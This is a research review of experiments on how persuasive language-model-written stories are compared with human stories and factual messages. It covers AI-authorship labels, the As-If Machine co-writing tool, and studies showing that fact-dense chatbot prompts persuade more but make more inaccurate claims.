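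The texts show how a model can turn a fact into an event. The report states that wildlife has increased in reforested areas. In the letter, the writer goes hiking in a former dustbowl and finds it full of butterflies and birdsong. The report also lists solar panels and vertical gardens in city architecture, which the letter-writer sees from an apartment window. In the letter about the rejected policies, the writer sees smog from the same window.

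This pairing makes it unusually clear how much depends on the policy, because the reader sees the same life with and without it. Facts and an outcome were apparently enough to produce a warm, detailed letter, but the other story elements are thin. The letter-writer looks out of the window and goes hiking, but wants nothing in particular and overcomes nothing. The hopeful letter covers obstacles with little more than a remark that the transition "had its challenges". It also spells out conclusions for the reader, such as "The preservation policies really worked."

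Supplying the facts also did not prevent new claims from appearing. The gloomy letters blame the failure partly on misinformation campaigns by fossil fuel companies and on property developers who blocked efficiency rules, and they mention great fires in 2039. None of this is in the corresponding report. Powdthavee and colleagues describe the letters as presenting the same content in another form, but the letters also assign blame, which could itself affect readers.

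The letters did not detectably increase support for the policies compared with the reports. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, readers of the letters also thought the good future less likely, rating it 4.29 or 4.40 on a seven-point scale, against 4.70 for readers of the reports. A resolution can depend on the right action and still seem too good to be true. The third prompt for Harnby therefore includes a limitation of the barrier among its facts:

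> Write a story of about 250 words that persuades residents of Harnby to vote for the flood-barrier levy.
>
> Facts: The levy is £48 a year per household for 12 years and would pay for the whole barrier. The 2020 flood entered 212 homes and shops despite sandbags. Engineers estimate that the barrier would have protected 190 of them. Some cellars would still fill with groundwater.
>
> Plot: A few years after the vote, the river rises overnight to its 2020 level. A cobbler who opposed the levy because of its cost can neither replace his stitching machine nor carry it upstairs. The barrier closes. His cellar fills, but the shop stays dry.
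>
> Rules: Take every statement about floods, the barrier and the levy from the facts. Invent only the cobbler and his shop. Do not name his feelings or state a lesson. Add a note that he is fictional.

The engineers estimate that the barrier would have protected about nine in ten of the flooded buildings, so a dry shop is a typical outcome. The note at the end probably doesn't make the story much less persuasive, since such labels generally made no difference in Green and Brock's experiments. A model can still break any of these rules, so someone has to check the finished story against the facts.

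### Dividing the work among several model calls

All three prompts for Harnby have a model plan and write a story in a single step. The tightest specifications split the work into stages, each with its own instructions, and pass the result of each stage to the next.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a web application that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future, so the reader is both the protagonist and a co-author. One scenario involved cuts to American science funding, and another a cyberattack on satellites. Participants first filled in a form. For the satellite scenario, they entered where they lived, which satellite-dependent service they relied on most, how long their cash would last, and whom they would most want to reach if the phones went down.

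The application turns the answers into a short profile. Four agents, each a separate call to a language model, then work from the profile and the researchers' description of the scenario.

| Agent | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Initializer | Scenario and profile | A personalized opening, which the participant sees |
| Predictor | Scenario and profile | A forecast of how the event would affect this person |
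| Storyteller | The opening and the forecast effects | A plot that connects them, which the participant does not see |
| Autocompleter | Profile, event, plot and the text so far | A few words that could come next |

The Initializer, Predictor and Storyteller run once, before the writing begins. In the satellite study, the opening had to be at least 100 words and the plot about 100 words. The participant then continued the story for seven minutes. When they paused mid-sentence for 0.3 seconds, the Autocompleter offered a continuation of 10 to 30 tokens, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore by continuing to type.

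Suppose a nurse in Harnby uses a version of this system for the levy. She reports that she works nights and keeps her late father's piano on the ground floor. The Initializer might write an opening in which a flood warning reaches her phone halfway through a shift. The Predictor might forecast a closed road, a ruined piano and three months in a rented room, and the Storyteller would put these in order. If she typed "I rang next door and" and paused, the Autocompleter might suggest "asked whether the water had reached the step".

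Because the plot stays hidden, whoever sets up the scenario can steer the story without writing it, but only loosely. Across the two studies, participants accepted about 17% of suggestions (4,068 of 23,496). In the science-funding version, participants complained most often about unwelcome suggestions, and some found that the system kept returning to the scenario. For the satellite study, the researchers told the Autocompleter to add a new action, detail or event each time and not to repeat itself.

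The instructions forbid the Autocompleter from telling participants what they thought or felt. In early informal tests, someone would type "I was" and the system would complete the sentence with an emotion the person did not have. Users often objected, so the instructions now tell the Autocompleter to continue the action and let readers infer any emotion from events. They also forbid metaphor and sentimentality. In the finished stories, words such as "feel", "wonder" and "panic" came disproportionately from participants, while the accepted suggestions supplied more of the physical setting, with words like "street" and "kitchen". The ban was meant to produce this division, but the researchers did not test a version without it for comparison.

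The ban does not prevent every unwelcome claim about a person's life. Two participants in the satellite study complained that suggestions added untrue details, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

The scenario descriptions are themselves long prompts, and they are strictest about obstacles and endings. The satellite description sets out the first hours, the cause, the first day and the days that follow. It bars the agents from letting money alone solve the problem and requires the plot to end with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot".

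The ending must depend on the action advocated, but readers have to infer that link here because nobody in the story takes any action on satellite security. The description tells the agents to reveal that attackers got in through a weakness in the network's software, which suggests that better security might have stopped them. Participants did become more supportive of spending on satellite security, but 13 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story did not explain how the attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent one. In the story of the nurse in Harnby, a single line could supply the missing explanation, such as a neighbour mentioning that the town had voted the barrier down.

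In the science-funding scenario, Ashkinaze and colleagues had a character state the link between funding and the participant's wait for care. The participant phones for a specialist appointment and learns that the wait is 14 months. The scheduler explains that the hospital has lost a federal training grant and now trains 12 specialists a year, down from 20. Some participants accepted that waits can be long but doubted that funding was the reason. Others became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they thought less about science funding policy.

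The 14-month wait was also among the most praised and most criticized features of the scenario. It helped some people imagine the consequences and gave others a definite claim to reject. The figure of 190 protected buildings in Harnby carries a similar risk. It makes the barrier easier to picture, but it also gives a resident who distrusts the engineers something specific to dispute.

### Testing one element at a time

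No experiment appears to have varied the protagonist, stakes, obstacles and resolution of model-written stories one at a time and measured the effect of each on belief. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their system only as a whole, without isolating the personalization, the opening or the co-writing. Hackenburg and colleagues varied entire strategies, so their results cannot show which part of a story produced the effect.

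The climate letters come closest to testing a single element. The stranger's letter and the child's letter tell nearly the same story and differ mainly in who tells it. Parents who read their own child's letter were no more supportive of the policies than those who read the stranger's (p = 0.68) and no more likely to donate (p = 0.82). The comparison is imperfect because parents in the child condition also filled in details and chose an avatar, and the child's letters mention a wedding that the stranger's do not. It also varies only the narrator's relationship to the reader, so it does not test whether a story needs a central character.

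Research on human storytelling has had the same difficulty. Gooch (2018), writing about politicians' stories, pointed out that earlier studies had not separated the effect of personalization from the effect of the surrounding narrative. A message about a named flood victim has both a person and a plot, while a table of flood damage has neither, so comparing the two can't show which matters.

Language models could make such tests easier. Argyle et al. (2025) suggest using them to write variations of an argument in a consistent tone, style and format, so that incidental differences between messages do not distort the comparison. Argyle et al. prompted GPT-4 to use different approaches to persuade Americans about immigration and schools. Researchers could use the same method to rewrite the cobbler's story, changing one element and keeping the rest as constant as possible.

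Four elements with two versions each give 16 possible stories, but testing them need not take 16 times as many readers, because every reader contributes to the test of every element. With 100 readers per story, or 1,600 in all, 800 would read the strong version of any given element and 800 the weak one, about enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Testing whether two elements reinforce each other takes more readers. If the effect of a good resolution were 0.14 standard deviations larger when the stakes were high than when they were low, researchers would need about 6,400 readers in all to detect the difference as reliably.

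Deleting an element would not work well, because a story without obstacles is shorter and one without a protagonist is hardly a story. It would be better to replace the stitching machine with a doormat, or divide the events among several shopkeepers.

To test the effect of the resolution, researchers could keep the cobbler's night word for word and change only the last few sentences, so that either the barrier closes or the rain stops. If both versions raised support for the levy equally, the story would probably be working by making floods feel important. If only the barrier version raised support, readers would be responding to what the ending implies about the levy.

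## Do readers respond to a model's story as they do to a person's?

Most estimates of how much stories change beliefs come from stories that people wrote. These estimates apply to a language model's stories only if readers respond to both in the same way. Readers might respond differently because a model may write differently from a person, or because they learn that a model wrote the story, even when the words are the same.

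Researchers can separate the two effects by collecting stories from both kinds of author and assigning the labels at random, so that some labels are false. Suppose readers then rated their transportation, or absorption in the story, on a seven-point scale, with these made-up averages:

| | Label names a human author | Label names an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the story | 5.0 | 4.6 |
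| A model wrote the story | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The rows differ by 0.1 points, which is the effect of the text, and the columns differ by 0.4 points, which is the effect of the label. Someone who compared only the honestly labelled stories would see a gap of 0.5 points and might attribute all of it to the model's writing.

### ChatGPT's versions of research stories

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, used this kind of design on stories meant to persuade. They took stories from published social science studies and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions from descriptions of them. More than 2,000 people took part in three preregistered experiments. Chu and Liu told half of them that an AI had written their story.

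Readers who saw the AI label were less absorbed, raised more objections and ended up with weaker story-consistent beliefs, whether ChatGPT or a person had written the story. The text itself had a less uniform effect. The table shows how readers responded to ChatGPT's stories compared with the human ones, according to Chu and Liu.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Similar | Lower | Similar |
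| Counterarguing | Lower | Similar | Lower |

ChatGPT's stories were often similar to the human ones in persuasiveness, meaning only that the experiment detected no difference. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), a University of Florida press release about the research, adds that the computer's stories were worse at transporting readers, but that was true in only one of the three experiments.

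These results fit poorly with the theory that absorption keeps readers from objecting. If absorption were the whole explanation, readers would have objected more to the less absorbing stories in Study 2, but they did not. In the other two studies, readers were about equally absorbed in both versions but objected less to ChatGPT's.

Perhaps readers object only when the text gives them a reason to and they have attention to spare. In the story about the carbon monoxide alarm, Dilys Pugh's legs give way, and a few sentences later she drags her son downstairs. Even a reader absorbed in the scene might ask how she managed it. A duller version could remove the objection by explaining that she crawled to a window and recovered her strength. Boredom might also play a part, since a bored reader may not bother to argue with a story. That could help explain Study 2, but not the two studies in which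 absorption was similar.

Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluency and logical coherence make its stories believable, while its lack of lived experience and creativity limits them as stories. In an article for general readers in the Macau Daily Times, they reported that ChatGPT's stories had longer sentences and paragraphs and strong links between ideas, whereas the human writers varied their style more. A model's story could therefore absorb readers less but seem more plausible, and so change beliefs about as much as a person's. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, because the experiments varied the author and the label but not coherence or vividness.

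### One hundred prompts, answered twice

*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) compared a much wider range of stories. The team wrote 100 prompts, each asking for a story of up to 400 words that was as entertaining as possible. The prompts differed only in their subject, such as "a creative saleswoman". A different German student answered each one, with 50 minutes and no internet connection. In September 2023 the team gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5.

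A program then counted how many words in each text belonged to certain categories. The team had chosen categories that theory connects with transportation.

| Share of all words | Students | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| First-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Words for space, time and motion | 22.2% | 20.1% |
| Words for positive emotion | 3.6% | 5.5% |

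Characters in ChatGPT's stories almost never said "I". The stories were also more cheerful and shorter, averaging 318 words against 406. The two sets did not differ in negative emotion or in words for seeing, hearing and feeling.

Next, 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, and the questionnaire did not mention AI until the end. Transportation averaged 4.90 out of 7 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Readers enjoyed the two sets equally and found them equally novel and thought-provoking. So a free 2023 chatbot roughly matched students who had most of an hour to write, though its stories drew readers in slightly less.

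In a statistical analysis, the shortage of pronouns accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in transportation. Neither length nor cheerfulness reliably explained any of it. Appel and colleagues infer that ChatGPT gave readers fewer chances to adopt a character's viewpoint. That is plausible, but they did not test it by adding or removing pronouns, and pronouns tend to occur with other features of a text, such as dialogue and first-person narration. A pronoun count may therefore partly measure how closely a text stays with its characters. Asking a model for a first-person narrator might not close the gap by itself, since the health studies in Green and Appel's review showed no clear gain in transportation from first-person narration.

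The experiment did not measure belief, and its prompts were for entertaining stories, so it provides little direct evidence about persuasion. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations in transportation might barely reduce a story's effect on belief, since absorption explained very little of stories' advantage in Oschatz and Marker's analysis.

Readers in the experiment who suspected an AI author tended to be less absorbed in the story (a correlation of −0.18) and to consider the writer less expert (−0.43). Their suspicion may have caused these reactions, or a poor story may have made them suspicious. To find out which, researchers have to control what readers believe about the author.

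### An AI label on a human story

Messingschlager and Appel (2022) studied this question before ChatGPT existed, in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*. People had written every story in their two experiments, so any difference between the groups had to come from what readers believed about who wrote them. In the first experiment, 325 Germans read about a couple saying a final goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Some first read that the author was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956 and a former student at Dartmouth College. The others first read a short introduction to creative AI, which mentioned that the term AI originated at Dartmouth in 1956.

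Transportation averaged 4.91 out of 7 among readers told the author was human and 4.35 among those told it was an AI, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. That is about twice the difference that Appel and colleagues later found between actual human and AI texts. It may overstate a label's everyday effect, because the researchers excluded 71 people who could not recall the supposed author, and many readers would probably miss a small disclosure at the foot of a web page. The AI introduction was also longer than the human one, which may have affected the result, though the researchers saw no sign that it did.

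The second experiment, with 489 Americans, found the same penalty of 0.45 for stories about everyday life. The estimated penalty for science fiction was 0.17, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers consider a machine better qualified to write about robots than about family life. The penalty did not depend on the personal traits they measured in either experiment, including openness to experience and, in the second, attitudes to AI.

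A much larger project has since found a similar penalty but not the exception. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT that were labeled as written by either a machine or a human. The AI label lowered ratings for poetry and prose, in first and third person, and even when the characters were aliens, animals or robots. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the bias persisted despite the researchers' several attempts to reduce it.

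Not every experiment finds a penalty. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no statistically significant differences in readers' overall ratings of short fiction, which averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations. With about 250 readers divided among three conditions, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a penalty as large as Messingschlager and Appel's but could easily have missed a small one. The low score for unlabelled stories is another reason for caution, because it suggests that naming any author, even an AI, does not lower a story's ratings compared with naming none.

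### The study behind the August 2026 headlines

Time brought the subject to a wide audience on 4 August 2026 with *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging*. The article draws on *Bot or not* (2026), a Villanova University study by Sears and Weisberg published in *Judgment and Decision Making*.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes a study in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Each story was labeled as the work of a human or an AI, and some labels were false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that they gained another 3% when readers believed a person had written them.

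These percentages are hard to compare with other results. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3, they would amount to advantages of about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations for the AI text and 0.1 for the human label. On those assumptions, the text mattered more than the label, the reverse of what the earlier experiments suggest. The difference could be due to readers becoming more used to AI writing since 2022, improvements in the model, or the choice of stories.

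That last possibility is the main weakness of the study. Three stories are too few to represent human writing, even if many readers make the ratings of these six stories more precise. One dull story among the three would lower the human average however many people took part, and a different three might have won. Appel and colleagues had far fewer readers but 100 stories from each side, so a single bad story could hardly affect their result.

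In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. About 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other; guessing would give 50% in both. Unless the first experiment was very small, 40% is too low to be guesswork. Readers may have noticed a difference and assumed that the story they liked better was the human one. People who reported more experience with AI did better, but those who knew more about fiction did not. Appel and colleagues had similarly found that only heavy chatbot users gave higher AI ratings to the texts that came from ChatGPT.

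### Whether newer models change the picture

Later models tend to do better in tests against human writers. GPT-3.5 wrote slightly less absorbing stories than students. GPT-4's stories mostly matched those Chu and Liu took from research. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), they equalled or beat highly rated Reddit stories on a scale of psychological depth. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

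In an informal test, the fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025) posted eight very short stories on his blog and asked readers to rate them and guess which were written by AI. He and three other established authors had written four, and ChatGPT 5 had written the rest. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 people took part. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one of them came first. Lawrence warned that the test was not rigorous. The readers were volunteers who knew some of the stories came from a machine, and there were only four stories on each side.

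The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the human writers changed along with the models, from students to Reddit users to professional novelists working at an unusual length. Reports of the Villanova study identify the model only as ChatGPT, so we can't tie its result to a particular generation of models. All of these tests also used short texts, and most readers saw only one or two of them. Someone who reads dozens of a model's stories may tire of recurring names and settings.

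The more important limitation for persuasion is that the newer tests measured quality, enjoyment or engagement rather than belief. Chu and Liu's experiments with GPT-4 remain the best evidence here on how a model's story affects belief compared with a person's, and they suggest that the effects are roughly equal. A current model's stories might be more persuasive than a person's, but higher entertainment ratings would not prove it. In the experiment by Appel and colleagues, readers who enjoyed a story more also tended to report more transportation, with a correlation of 0.70, yet only transportation differed between the human and AI stories.

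### Stories, policy messages and labels

AI labels seem to matter less when a model argues for a policy than when it tells a story. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that AI-written policy messages changed people's opinions about as much with an AI label as without one. But in Chu and Liu's experiments, the label weakened beliefs consistent with the story.

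Part of the contrast may come from what researchers measured. Most studies of labels on stories asked how good or absorbing the story was, while Gallegos and colleagues asked about the policy. A reader can think less of a text and still come to agree with it. If people had rated the policy messages for warmth or craft, an AI label might have lowered those scores too. The difference in measures can't explain Chu and Liu's result for beliefs, but that result comes from one research team and one generation of ChatGPT. No experiment here put the same labels on a story and an argument for the same claim, so it is still a hypothesis that labels affect the two forms differently.

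Readers may nevertheless trust a model's story less than a person's. Messingschlager and Appel draw on research showing that people credit machines with some ability to plan and act, but little ability to feel. Putting together an argument requires only the ability to plan, and a reader can check whether a flood barrier costs £48 a year regardless of who wrote the figure. With a story, the reader has to trust the author's account of what fear or grief is like. Someone who believes that the author has never felt either may withhold that trust from the first line.

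An AI label has a different effect from a "fiction" label, which generally made no difference in Green and Brock's experiments. Readers apparently do not need the events in a story to have happened, but the experiments with AI labels suggest that many want a human to have imagined them. When a story is presented as someone's real experience of a flood, for example, an AI label also reveals that nobody had that experience. The same label on a list of flood statistics does not make the numbers any harder to check.

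## Does a language model persuade better with a story or with facts?

In a very large experiment on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues found that language models changed people's opinions more when told to persuade with facts than when told to use storytelling. Two smaller projects had models write stories about possible futures. One compared the stories with a list of facts and found no difference in policy support. The other found that the stories had clear effects, but didn't compare them with facts.

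### Storytelling among eight prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, had them chat with a model instructed to win their support for it, and then asked for the ratings again. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as cats or office work. The researchers adjusted the effects for people's initial ratings. The three studies had 42,357 different participants, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977.

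Models moved opinion by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points with the information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Effect relative to the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Use any of the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 |
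| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 |

Asking a model to tell stories made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded people, compared with giving it no particular strategy (the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points). A storytelling model moved opinion about 2.3 points less than one that concentrated on facts. Storytelling conversations still moved opinion by roughly 8 points, compared with 6 or 7 for a single 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

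The results varied between rounds. Storytelling did 0.75 points better than the basic prompt in one round of conversations, all with GPT-4o, and 0.80 points worse in the last study, whose models included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but the estimates from the four rounds vary a little more than would be expected by chance (p ≈ 0.03). Some models may tell more persuasive stories than others, but other details also changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell whether the choice of model explains the variation.

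A chat may also be a poor setting for a story. Readers become absorbed by staying in a scene, but these participants had to stop every minute or so to type a reply. The researchers assigned no strategy to the 200-word messages, so they never tested an uninterrupted story. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI. The prompt told the model to open with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online, which may sound odd coming from a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that storytelling could work better for a human persuader, for example if people think an AI lacks empathy. This fits Chu and Liu's experiments, in which readers raised more objections to a story when it was labeled as written by an AI.

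To check that the models followed their prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for each strategy. The requested strategy got the highest average score under every prompt. No person checked these grades, and nobody scored the conversations for narrativity, so it is unclear how much storytelling participants saw.

Labels in other studies need the same caution. In research on explaining automated decisions, "narrative explanation" can mean any explanation written in prose instead of shown in a chart. "We refused the loan mainly because your income is low" would qualify, even though it doesn't follow a character through events. An experiment that finds such sentences persuasive is evidence about prose, not stories.

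### What five fewer claims might cost

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute their results to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. In a message about the Harnby flood barrier, "the 2020 flood entered 212 homes and shops" counts as one claim. "The cobbler sat on the stairs and listened to the water" counts as none, because nobody could look it up. GPT-4o counted the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts.

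Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). In the next table, the predicted advantage is the difference in claims between the information and storytelling prompts, multiplied by 0.30.

| Round | Claims, information | Claims, storytelling | Predicted advantage of information | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
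| Study 1, first conversation | 8.86 | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.05 |
| Study 1, second conversation | 7.98 | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.89 |
| Study 2 | 9.12 | 3.54 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Study 3 | 21.80 | 6.90 | 4.47 | 3.62 |

Facts persuaded better than stories in all four rounds, and in three of them the gap was almost exactly what the claim counts predict. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers estimated the rate used in the prediction from these same conversations.

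We can use the rate to estimate roughly how much persuasion is lost when a story replaces claims. Suppose a campaign's chatbot spends part of each conversation on the cobbler's story and therefore makes five fewer claims. If every claim caused 0.30 points of persuasion, the chatbot would lose 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points, or between 1.2 and 1.9 allowing for the uncertainty in the rate. That is nearly a fifth of an 8-point effect. The story would have to make up those 1.5 points through sympathy or suspense before it was worth telling.

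But the rate may not reflect a causal effect of the claims. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of claims, and a prompt changes many things at once. The information prompt also told the model to correct common misconceptions and to explain abstract ideas through analogies. Either could persuade people without additional claims.

Several results do not fit a fixed rate of persuasion per claim. In Study 3, the debate, mixed and norms prompts each produced about 12 or 13 claims per conversation, compared with about 4 for the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, each should have beaten the basic prompt by more than 2 points. The mixed prompt gained 1.87 points and debate 1.16, while norms lost 0.91. Hearing how many other people support a policy may be less convincing than hearing what the policy does. Storytelling also produced about 2.6 more claims per conversation than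 the basic prompt in that study, but was if anything less persuasive.

Training also increased persuasion by more than the added claims would explain. In Study 2, the researchers used a reward model to pick, from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the one it predicted would persuade most. With Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims, which would be worth about 0.35 points. The rest must have come from other changes, such as better choice of claims or better wording.

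Evidence probably helps to some extent. In studies that didn't involve AI, O'Keefe and Hoeken found that messages with more evidence were reliably more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. To isolate the effect of the claims themselves, researchers would have to tell the same model to make exactly five or exactly ten claims for the same policy, and keep the tone and length of the conversations as similar as possible.

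### More claims, more mistakes

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of all claims did. In Study 3, the share was lower when models had the information prompt. Effects are in points, relative to the control group.

| Model | Claims, information prompt | Accurate | Effect | Claims, other prompts | Accurate | Effect |
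|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |

With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, participants in the information group heard roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two under the other prompts. Grok-3 made the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Perhaps people noticed some of its errors, or perhaps 35 claims were too many to take in during a short chat.

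The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, less persuasive (by 0.73 points, p = 0.16). Across the conditions in Study 3, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. Fine-tuning Llama models on successful earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, with no apparent loss of persuasiveness. A campaign that gives its chatbot checked facts might therefore keep most of the persuasive effect.

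The researchers compared the information prompt only with all the other prompts combined, so it is unclear whether storytelling is any more accurate. The accuracy measure also suits arguments better than stories, because a fact-checker can look up a hospital waiting time but can't check what an unnamed person supposedly told a chatbot.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that AI could become more persuasive than elite human persuaders, because no person can produce so much relevant information so quickly. In Study 3, the information prompt yielded about 22 claims per conversation. In a nine-minute chat, that is about one every 25 seconds, including the time the participant spends typing. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which language models were more persuasive than people with an incentive to succeed.

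If a model persuaded people better than a skilled person did, that would fit the information account, but the model might also have chosen its claims better or written more in the time available. A fairer test would limit the model to the number of claims the human makes, or give the human a researcher who supplies facts on demand. If information density is the model's main advantage, either change should narrow the gap. A campaigner whose own house flooded would still have the advantage of being able to tell a true personal story, which a model cannot do.

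### Empathy without more support

Powdthavee and colleagues compared the climate letters with facts more directly by having some parents read bulleted reports on the same two futures instead. The reports list outcomes without evidence that the policies would produce them, so they are not full arguments.

| | Report | Stranger's letter | Child's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050, from 1 to 7 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |
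| Support for the climate policies, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.73 |
| Donated their bonus to a tree-planting charity | 46.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% |

The letters raised empathy by about 0.4 standard deviations but did not change support. For the stranger's letter, the confidence interval makes an advantage of more than about 0.11 standard deviations unlikely. Human-written stories outperform non-stories by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, so the letters probably did no better and may have done worse. Parents who read the report already averaged 5.78 out of 7, which left limited room for improvement.

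Each parent could keep 50 cents or donate it, and those who read the letters donated slightly more often than those who read the report. This difference could easily be due to chance. But the interval for the child's letter runs from 2 percentage points below the report to 10 above, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect.

Empathy rose but support for the policies did not, even though parents with more empathy supported the policies more, by 0.52 points for each point of empathy. If empathy had caused that support, the stranger's letter should have raised support by about 0.3 points. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that this gain may have been cancelled because readers of the letters thought the good future less likely, but by their own estimates that could explain a loss of only about 0.1 points. A simpler explanation is that people who care about future generations also tend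 to favour climate policy, and that a letter can make people care more without changing their views on policy.

Fear and motivation to act were the feelings most closely associated with support, and people who read the letters also felt no more of either than people who read the report. They did not picture life in 2050 more vividly either. Vivid imagery is one of the main things a story should provide, so the letters may have been weak stories.

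All these figures leave out many of the parents. Of the 3,000 people recruited, 2,422 passed the checks for attention and data quality. Powdthavee and colleagues then dropped 768 who had not read both versions of the future, which left 659 people in the report group and 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups started out about equal, as the plan for 1,000 people in each implies, about 82% of the report group read both texts, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups. This is probably because the letters are several times longer than the reports.

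Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people don't drop out for reasons connected with the treatment. Parents who finished two long letters from the future may have been more patient or more sympathetic from the start than those who skimmed two lists. This difference could explain part of the rise in empathy. In the most extreme case, where the missing readers were all among the least empathic, it could explain most or all of the rise. The remaining groups were similar in politics, income and education, so the real bias is probably much smaller. The same bias would also have made the letters look better at raising policy support, yet they showed no gain.

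The researchers planned the exclusion in advance, so they did not choose it to improve their results. But planning it does not make the remaining groups comparable again. The usual solution is to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they read the texts, and the researchers report no such analysis. Such an analysis would also have counted it against a format when people stopped reading. If more than a third of people give up on a story, it has to persuade the rest much more to have the same overall effect.

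### Stories about the participant's own life

Ashkinaze and colleagues got stronger results with the As-If Machine, their tool for co-writing stories about science-funding cuts or a satellite cyberattack. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured attitudes to the policy and psychological closeness, meaning how relevant the risk seemed to the person's own life.

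In the table, effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellites (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36* | 0.38* |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80* | 0.90* |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16* | 0.54* |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67* |

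The system made both risks feel closer, but it clearly changed attitudes only in the satellite study. The expert-written stories were easy to outperform, because attitudes after reading them were about 0.06 standard deviations lower than after unrelated writing in the science study and 0.13 higher in the satellite study.

Neither comparison group received a factual argument, so these experiments do not test whether a story about someone's own life persuades better than facts about it. The information in the story may even have caused most of the change in attitudes. In the satellite study, 35% of the substantive comments about what worked described discovering how much the participant relied on satellites, often for paying by card. People who wrote about a celebrity had no chance to learn this. A plain list of the services that would fail, based on the same personal details, might have changed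 attitudes just as much. Researchers could test this by giving one group the system's personal forecast as bullet points and having another group co-write the story.

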